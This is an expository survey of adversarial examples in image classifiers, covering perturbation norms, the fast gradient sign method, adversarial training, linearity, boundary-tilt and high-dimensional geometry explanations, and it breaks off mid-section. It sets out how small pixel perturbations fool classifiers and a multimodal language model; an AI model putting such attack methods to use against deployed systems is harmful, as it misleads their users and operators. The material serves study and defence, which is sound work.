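# Why classifiers misclassify adversarial examples, and what the examples can teach about a classifier

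## Adversarial examples and the facts an explanation must cover

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer where a person sees no reason for one. For example, an object-recognition network labels a photograph correctly, someone adds a pattern too faint to notice, and the network then labels the altered photograph an ostrich. This example comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, which also named the phenomenon.

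Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, date the first publication on fooling classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and after them Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing the e-mails. The 2013 examples were new because they required so little change and because they fooled ordinary object recognisers, which had no security purpose.

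### The classifier and its boundary

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point x with 3,072 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. A photograph from the larger ImageNet collection, at the usual size, has 150,528. The network turns x into one score per class, the logits z₁(x), …, z_k(x), and a function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

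p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The network's answer is the class with the largest p_i, and its confidence is that p_i. With two classes and logits of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the answer is "cat" with confidence 0.73.

The decision rule is the whole function from input to label that the trained network computes, even if no one can put it into words. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. With two classes, these are the images for which both logits are equal. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest point on that boundary. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which a score changes as that value increases slightly. Training a network already requires computing gradients with respect to its weights, and the same method can compute them for the pixels with little extra computation.

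### What counts as small

If a classifier correctly labels an image x as y, a perturbation δ makes x + δ an adversarial example when the classifier gives x + δ a different label and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit fixed in advance. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Except possibly when the margin equals ε, the image has an adversarial example exactly when its margin is smaller than ε.

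Three measures of size are common. L0 counts how many values changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. Two changes to an image of only four grey pixels show how they differ:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0, 0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

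The two changes are the same size in L2. A limit of 0.1 in L∞ allows the faint change spread over all four pixels but rules out the single bright dot, while a limit of one pixel in L0 does the reverse. The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of a digital image. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that researchers usually allow when they measure in L2. Researchers use these measures in place of a theory of what people can see, and Serban and colleagues count the choice of measure among the open questions.

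### Searching for a perturbation, and training against the search

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attack turns this round: the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one step is often enough:

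δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Every pixel value moves by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and bring the image back within the limit whenever it moves outside. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that label instead. These attacks assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the weights. A "black-box" attacker can only send the system inputs and see its outputs.

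Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In its usual form it looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

so that the network learns from the worst perturbation the attack can find at each moment. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler mixture, half ordinary loss and half loss after a single gradient-sign step, on a network that reads the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. Before the treatment the network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Afterwards it got 17.9% wrong. Training on random noise of the same size, their control, left the error at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations and hardly at all from the extra variety.

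The standard score for such a model is robust accuracy, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the limit produces a wrong answer. Nobody can search the whole region around an image, so a published figure is the share of images on which the attacks tried so far have failed, and the true value may be lower. The paper *RobustBench* introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, which uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treats AutoAttack as the standard tool, but it can miss perturbations that work. One CIFAR-10 entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack and fell to 64.20% when evaluators added perturbations made for a related model.

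### The first guess: pockets

Szegedy and colleagues began from an expectation that seemed safe. A change too small to see does not turn one object into another, so a network that does well on new photographs should give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each. To test this they looked for the nearest image that carried a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

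where f is the decision rule and r the perturbation. The exact problem is hard. They replaced it with an easier one, minimising c‖r‖ plus the loss for label l, and searched for a value of the constant c at which the answer flipped to l with as little distortion as possible. On AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

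They guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, which random sampling around an image almost never hits, but which are so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line yet come arbitrarily close to every point on it. This explanation assumed a very non-linear function, flexible enough to give sensible answers on natural photographs and strange ones where no photograph falls. In support, they calculated an upper bound on how far each layer of AlexNet can stretch the difference between two inputs. The product of the eight bounds is roughly 790,000, which would allow a tiny change at the input to become a large one at the output, but they pointed out that a large bound does not prove that this happens. They also wrote that they had no deep understanding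 of how often the pockets occur.

### The facts to be explained

Later work has added to what Szegedy and colleagues found. An account of the cause now has to fit at least these observations:

1. Nearly every network has adversarial examples unless someone trains it specially. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets 94.78% of clean test images right and 0.0% under attack.

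2. The changes are tiny. For small MNIST networks an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, on the scale from 0 to 1, was enough to bring accuracy down to zero.

3. In ordinary networks the perturbation looks like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the most damaging pattern for a simple classifier that only separates 3s from 7s, and even there a person could not readily see what the pattern had to do with either digit.

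4. Actual noise of the same size does almost nothing. Random distortion of 0.06 gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6% in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks, which already got 2.0% to 2.1% of undistorted digits wrong. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half the answers correct.

5. The examples transfer: a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common. Perturbations made for a network trained on the first half caused 5.9% errors in a network of the same design trained on the second. That is a weak effect, but enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 raised the errors to 43%, where noise of that size caused 2.7%.

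6. Adversarial training helps, and it usually costs accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture and found average losses, under L∞ limits, of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The ordinary models' scores come from published papers and model collections, and Bunzel did not re-run them, so the gaps are approximate. On MNIST the cost can vanish: Goodfellow and colleagues' network made slightly fewer errors on clean digits after adversarial training (0.84% against 0.94%).

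7. Robust models behave in ways that people can read more easily. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their network became more localised and interpretable. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a class with more than 90% confidence. An ordinary network accepts images that still look like noise. So does a model with 43% robust accuracy. In one with 71%, some of the resulting horses, dogs and deer are recognisable, though most classes still yield nothing a person could name.

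8. A network can learn something true from adversarial examples with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained only on such images go on to classify ordinary photographs far better than chance.

Rare pockets would explain why noise is harmless and why classifiers score well on ordinary test images. They don't explain transfer well, because if the pockets are accidents of one network's training, a network trained on different images should have them somewhere else. Linear classifiers are a bigger problem for this explanation. A linear classifier assigns each class a convex region with flat sides, which leaves no room for pockets. Yet the linear classifiers in Szegedy and colleagues' tables failed completely at average distortions between 0.06 and 0.14, compared with about 0.06 for the networks with two hidden layers. Extreme non-linearity therefore can't be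 necessary for adversarial examples.

### Robustness in 2026

After more than a decade of work, classifiers resist adversarial examples better, but the problem remains unsolved. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the 8/255 limit and an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images, after training with 300 million additional synthetic pictures. An influential adversarially trained model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table was 42.66%. For ImageNet, at half the limit, Bunzel lists a best figure of 62.12%. That figure may be too high, because it rests on AutoAttack alone and a further attack lowered the same method's CIFAR-10 score by two points. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Systems that answer questions about pictures are vulnerable too. In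 *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which joins an image encoder to a language model, and its average accuracy over four question sets fell from 54.55% to zero. Their preferred defended version kept 30.2% under attack but lost about five points on clean images. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model from 2023, so these numbers do not measure the strongest systems of 2026. Resistance to small perturbations also does not carry over to every kind of difficult image. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found that robust versions of the widely used image encoder CLIP can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones to "natural" adversarial images, among which they include pictures containing misleading words.

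The remaining questions are what causes the error and what it can teach about the classifier. The cause could be the shape of the function that the network computes, the geometry of a space with thousands of dimensions, the training procedure, or the data. Each adversarial example is an input that the classifier and a person label differently, so it ought to carry some information about what the classifier's decision rule responds to and what it fails to require.

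## Small changes that add up in nearly linear networks

The pocket explanation blamed extreme non-linearity. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. Their argument starts from a classifier with two classes and the score s(x) = w·x + b. Here w holds one weight for each pixel value, and w·x is the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by its pixel value. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

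w·(x + δ) − w·x = w·δ

whatever the image is. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every value by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. That perturbation is δ = ε·sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, and the total is

ε·‖w‖₁ = ε·m·n

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, m is their average size and n is the number of inputs. The limit ε stays the same as images get larger, but the change in the score grows with n.

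For an ImageNet photograph with n = 150,528 input values, weights of size m = 0.01, and ε = 1/255 (one step in pixel value), the aligned change is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the difference between two logits, this is enough to move the classifier from 95% confidence in one class to 95% confidence in the other. If the signs of the perturbation are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical change is ε·m·√n, about 0.015. The aligned perturbation is stronger by a factor of √n, here 388, which explains why noise of the same size is harmless.

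The same algebra gives a linear classifier's margin, which is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁ in the L∞ norm and |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂ in the L2 norm. Here ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. Much of the later dispute is about how these two fractions behave as n grows.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but their parts are close to it. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes a positive input on unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one, so a ReLU network is exactly linear wherever the same units stay switched on. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers chose such units because they make training easier, and that they tune the older, S-shaped units to stay in their nearly straight middle range. If the loss J is also nearly straight around an image, then

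J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇ₓJ

and the gradient takes the place of w. The best perturbation is therefore the familiar single step ε·sign(∇ₓJ), known as the fast gradient sign method, which should raise the loss by about ε·‖∇ₓJ‖₁. For logistic regression, which is linear with two classes, it gives the worst possible perturbation exactly.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one step raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9%. The error rate of a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixels, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position of the image) had an error rate of 87.15% and an average confidence of 96.6%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The success of a single step is more important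 because it suggests that the loss does not curve sharply over that distance. If it did, its slope at x would be a poor guide to its value at x + δ. The paper also follows one MNIST digit along the gradient-sign direction through a trained network. The logits change in nearly straight pieces, and the wrong labels persist over a wide range of ε rather than the short interval that a small pocket of adversarial examples would produce.

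This view also offers an explanation of transfer. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the training data would produce, a perturbation aligned with one should be roughly aligned with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near learned centre points and is far from linear. When the deep network and the softmax classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not explain all of the shared mistakes. Combining twelve networks hardly helped, as an attack aimed at only one of them still gave the combination an error rate of 87.9%.

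### Does the score grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that although the change w·δ grows with n, so does the ordinary score w·x. If both grow at the same rate, the change is no larger relative to the score. They tested this on 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a method for finding the flat boundary with the widest margin. They trained one classifier on the usual 28 × 28 images and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which have about 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the classifiers get 99% of the test digits wrong took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier more vulnerable.

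The objection holds when the weights are correlated with the image, as they are here. Multiplying a smooth template by a smooth digit, pixel by pixel, gives products that mostly share a sign, so the score grows like n. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the products largely cancel and the score grows only like √n, while the change from an aligned perturbation still grows like n. The size of that change relative to the score therefore depends on the weights as well as the input's dimension.

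Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity alone is not sufficient to produce them. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained SVM ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to cross the SVM's boundary, and a person would also place that image between the classes. Tanay and Griffin also disputed that the linear classifier's perturbation on real digits is unreadable, because to them it looks much like the average 3 minus the average 7 and is large enough to see. The perturbations that fool deep networks on ImageNet are faint, finely grained and meaningless to the eye, so a linear classifier on MNIST may be a poor model of them.

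### A boundary tilted towards the data

An alternative explanation starts from the fact that natural images fill only a thin region of pixel space. An accurate classifier's boundary must cut that region in the right place, but it can do so at almost any angle. If the cut is very slanted, the boundary runs close alongside the data.

Suppose a two-dimensional dataset has one class around x₁ = 1 and the other around x₁ = −1, while x₂ barely varies, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The vertical boundary x₁ = 0 is at distance 1 from the centre of each class. If we replace it with x₁ + 100·x₂ = 0, the second term rarely exceeds 0.3 on ordinary data, so the new rule gives the same labels as long as x₁ stays well away from zero. But the distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary is now 1/√(1 + 100²), or about 0.01. Lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01 changes the label, and no test set would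 reveal this, because an x₂ of −0.01 is ten standard deviations away from anything in the data. Random changes of that size would often cross the boundary in two dimensions, but rarely in thousands, because a random change then has almost no component perpendicular to the boundary.

For bell-shaped data centred on the boundary, Tanay and Griffin calculated the share of labels that change when the boundary tilts from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂:

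(1/π) · [arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)]

Here r is the spread of the data in the thin direction divided by its spread in the wide one. With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a point on the wide axis.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. On 3s and 7s, this angle was about 4° when they penalised large weights heavily during training and about 83° when they barely penalised them. In the second case, the weights and the perturbations both looked like noise, and the perturbations were hard to see. These adversarial examples for a linear classifier resembled those for deep networks. They concluded that deep networks probably have a curved version of the same tilt, caused by overfitting.

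In another experiment, they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training and chose the penalty that gave the best test accuracy. The test error fell to 1.2%, but the tilt rose to about 86°. The more accurate classifier was also more fragile, so tilting can't simply be a symptom of overfitting in the usual sense. When they rescaled every direction of variation instead, the boundary came so close to the data that random noise could also change the answer, which does not happen in ordinary networks.

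A later paper, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt. The gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it would point along the region of natural images. This could explain why people find the perturbations of robust models easier to interpret.

### How input gradients grow with dimension

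Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, returned to the question of how large the weights are. The formula ε·m·n grows like n only if m stays fixed, and in practice it doesn't. Engineers give each new unit random weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, and the aligned change is

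ε · (1/√n) · n = ε·√n

For the ImageNet example, this gives about 1.5 instead of 5.9. That is still large, because the same scaling keeps the ordinary score at around 1 regardless of the number of pixels. The scaling also answers the objection about the score, at least before training, because the change a perturbation can cause grows like √n while the ordinary score does not.

Their theorem extends this from one unit to whole ReLU networks, fully connected or convolutional. It assumes that the initial weights are random in the standard way and independent between layers, and that the ReLUs switch off half of their inputs regardless of the weights. Under those assumptions, the amount by which a small perturbation can increase the loss grows like √n in almost any architecture. The proof adds up the contributions from every path between a pixel and the output. A layer with more connections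 has more paths, but its initial weights are smaller by just enough to compensate, so the details of the architecture cancel out. The theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

These results might not hold after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested them. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradients still grew in proportion to √n and vulnerability increased with it, while accuracy on clean images did not change. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at about the same training strength.

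Enlarging the pictures made the classifier worse in this experiment but not in the experiment with 3s and 7s. Regularisation probably explains the difference. The SVM's penalty on large weights leads it to the same smooth template at either size. A network starts with a separate random weight for every copy of a pixel, and ordinary training does not force those weights to shrink or match. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training the gradients got smaller on the training images and larger on the test images, and that the gap widened with √n. They suggest that a network may fall back towards its initial gradients away from its training points.

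### Networks with random weights

Several proofs show that a network with random initial weights has adversarial examples even before training. In these proofs, the network has one output f(x), whose sign is its answer, and the margin is the smallest L2 change to x that flips the sign. For a linear score with n random weights, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖₂·‖x‖/√n, so the margin is about ‖x‖/√n. For an ImageNet photograph, that is roughly 0.26% of the length of the image vector. It is harder to show that a deep network behaves similarly.

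*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for most random ReLU networks whose layers become rapidly narrower. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single gradient step is enough to find them in random two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this result to any fixed number of layers, and Montanari and Wu later removed the remaining condition on width. For random convolutional networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that the perturbations exist, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed how to find smaller ones.

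| Proof | Random network | Main conditions | L2 change, up to constants | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, each layer far narrower than the last | ‖x‖/√n, with logarithmic factors | Many small gradient steps |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, no exponential gap between widths | ‖x‖/√n | One gradient step |
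| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Fixed depth, enough channels at each position | At most about ‖x‖/√c, for c input channels per position | No method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units instead of ReLU | Fixed depth, width does not grow much between layers | ‖x‖/√n if most inputs are not near zero | One gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham only need the gradient to stay large along the path from the input x to the adversarial example. At any input, a ReLU layer acts like its weight matrix with the columns of the inactive units deleted. They prove that a random matrix with far more columns than rows can lose most of its columns and still produce outputs in every direction, shrunk by at most a constant factor. The gradient therefore can't vanish anywhere near x, though its direction may change, so following it downhill long enough must flip the sign of the network's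 output.

One long step requires more, since the gradient at the start has to remain a good guide to the end. This is where near-linearity comes back. Bartlett and colleagues prove that within a fairly large ball around x the gradient hardly changes at all. They split the change into one term per layer and bound each term using the narrowest layer before it, because that layer limits how many distinct directions can get through. Daniely and Mehalel use the same plan, and their version is easy to follow. Suppose |f(x)| is at most a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and it changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Then moving downhill for that distance lowers the output by at least

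(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the sign flips. To control the gradient they have to bound how far a random convolution can stretch its input. A Fourier decomposition splits the convolution into small independent blocks, one for each frequency, and standard results on random matrices then cover each block.

Daniely argues from rotations instead of gradients. Rotating the weights of a random first layer doesn't change their distribution, so giving an image to a random network is like giving a randomly rotated image to a fixed one. If a reasonable share of the rotated images gets each answer, nearly every rotation is close to some rotation with the opposite answer. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of large sets in high-dimensional spaces to lie close to almost every point.

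The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. A sharper proof would surely require less, but no network anyone has built meets this condition. Both convolutional theorems require the number of channels at each position to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of positions. An ordinary colour photograph has three channels and about 50,000 positions, whose logarithm is about 11, so the theorems fit a network that processes the picture in large patches better than one that processes it pixel by pixel. Bartlett and colleagues also show that adversarial examples become unlikely if the number of layers grows as a large enough power of the input dimension, because a random network then computes a nearly constant function.

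### From untrained networks to trained ones

A random network's two "classes" are arbitrary, so neither answer is correct, and the theorems establish only that almost every input lies close to one that gets the other answer. The usual random starting weights are enough to produce this sensitivity, so it doesn't have to be learned from data. The result also helps to explain why simple gradient attacks succeed. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks are fragile for the same reason.

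The evidence from trained networks is suggestive. The √n growth on enlarged images persisted after training, and the logits in the 2014 experiment were nearly linear along the attack. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd and found adversarial examples for most images at a distance of "a few units", although the hidden layers were all equally wide and so did not meet the theorem's condition. The random-network estimate for those images is 1 unit, up to constants and logarithms. The images had a length of 28, so a few units is still a sizeable change. A rough comparison on ImageNet gives a similar result. For pixel values around 0.5, ‖x‖/√n corresponds to a change of about 0.0013 per pixel, and the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed on AlexNet was five times that. Their attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, which is harder,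 and the theorems leave the constants open, so the two figures agree only loosely.

This account has more trouble explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two weight vectors drawn independently at random are almost perpendicular when n is large, so a perturbation aligned with the first acts on the second like ordinary noise. Yet networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share adversarial examples, even though they start from unrelated random weights. The starting weights may explain why some small perturbation fools a given network, but only the data and the training can explain why the same perturbation fools another.

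The theorems also do not show that every classifier must be fragile. Daniely and Schacham stress that the fragility comes from the network, and that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those where some other classifier would be robust. They consider those cases the interesting ones, because people do the same task without being fooled.

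## Short distances to error in high-dimensional space

The theorems about random weights attribute adversarial examples to the network. Another group of arguments uses properties of the input space instead, without reference to the network. If these arguments hold for photographs, any classifier that makes a few mistakes must have adversarial examples, regardless of its design or training.

Arguments that errors lie a short distance away in high-dimensional space rest on concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point is about 1/√n in size. For large n, each coordinate follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. Only 1% of all points therefore lie further than about 2.33/√n from the half of the sphere where the first coordinate is positive. For n = 150,528, the number of values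 in an ImageNet photograph, that distance is 0.006, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

The coloured set can be much smaller than half the sphere. A cap covering 1% of the sphere begins 0.006 above the equator, and widening it by 0.012 makes it cover 99%. Of all the sets that cover 1% of the sphere, a cap is the furthest from the other points on average, so a set of any other shape would be closer to them. If the coloured set consists of the points a classifier gets wrong, nearly every correctly classified point is very close to a misclassified one.

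### Mistakes in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this geometry to ordinary image classifiers. Suppose the decision boundary near a correctly classified image is flat and lies at distance d. Add Gaussian noise, an independent bell-shaped random amount with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. If 1% of the noisy copies get the wrong label, then d = 2.33σ. For an error rate μ below one half, the rule is

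d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve to its left. The whole noise vector has a typical length of σ√n, which does grow with the dimension. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, the two lengths compare as follows.

| Input values n | Distance to the boundary | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 5.54 |
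| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.23 | 38.8 |

If a classifier mislabels 1% of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, and its decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is about 2.3σ from the image. In three dimensions, that is further away than a typical noisy copy. For an ImageNet photograph, a typical noisy copy is about 388σ away, which is 167 times the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

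To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a many-step gradient attack could find. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that distance was close to what a flat boundary predicts. The largest departure was in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where errors were further away than predicted. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 caused an ImageNet network to output "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary would put a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one label can be far from the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

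Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to error regions of any shape, not only those with a flat boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This does not imply that the clean image is close to an error. For example, if a classifier is wrong exactly when the noise is longer than 99% of noise vectors, every error is about σ√n away from the clean image, although most noisy copies have one close by. Ford and colleagues found by measurement that clean images also have errors nearby. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception in their tests. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, which they attributed to a boundary that is far from flat.

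The result does not explain why networks make mistakes in heavy noise at all. Training on noisy images does not remove these mistakes. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Why random testing misses the nearby errors

The same geometry shows how rarely random noise finds these errors, even when it is much larger than the attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered an image at distance ε from a flat boundary and drew random perturbations from a ball of radius δ around it. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

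½·(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the shortest attack, this is about one in ten million. A tester who tries random perturbations would conclude that the classifier is stable.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used networks that each separate two classes. A gradient attack fooled these networks on about 90% of test images (the median over the class pairs they report). They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image the attack had fooled. With random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack's, the network's label changed at least once for 0.17% of these images. The share was 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, where n is larger, a standard ResNet-50's label changed for only 2.5% of the images the attack had fooled, even at ten times the length. The CIFAR-10 rates are higher than a flat boundary allows, either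 because the boundary bends towards the image or because the attack, which searched along a single direction, missed the shortest perturbation.

Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which high accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to attack occur together. The two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 2ε apart, and the classifier is the flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap, but in high dimensions nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so most points are about ε from the boundary and on the correct side. If points are spread evenly through the balls, with ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000 dimensions, the classifier mislabels at most about two points in a million. Yet moving almost any point slightly more than 0.05 straight towards the boundary changes its label. The same push works on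 most other points of the class, which resembles the way a perturbation made for one image can also work on others.

The model does not fully account for photographs, because an adversarial photograph of a cat is still plainly a cat. In the model, the classes are close together, so a point pushed to the boundary is equally near the centres of both, and nobody could say which class is correct.

### Two concentric spheres

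In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues avoided that ambiguity with an artificial task in which the correct label of every input is known. One class is a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other is a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

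They then ran an attack that moves only along the sphere, so every point it reaches is a legitimate input with a known label. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold itself, so an input doesn't have to leave the region of natural inputs to be adversarial. The distance of 0.18 is less striking, though, because the two spheres are only 0.3 apart. On photographs, by contrast, the perturbations are far smaller than the difference between a typical cat and a typical dog.

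Their theorem turns the cap argument into a limit on the average distance d(E) from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If the classifier gets a share p of that sphere right, with p at least one half, then

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n)

where O(…) hides a constant factor. The proof replaces the error set with a cap of the same size, the arrangement that keeps errors furthest away, and then uses the bell curve for a single coordinate. On the curve that Gilmer and colleagues plotted from this result, an error rate of one in ten million at n = 500 still keeps the average distance at about 0.23 or less. They trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance came close to the limit. So the networks' errors were about as far away as their number allowed, and on this task only fewer errors could make a network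 more robust.

The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero, and on this task it can be. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

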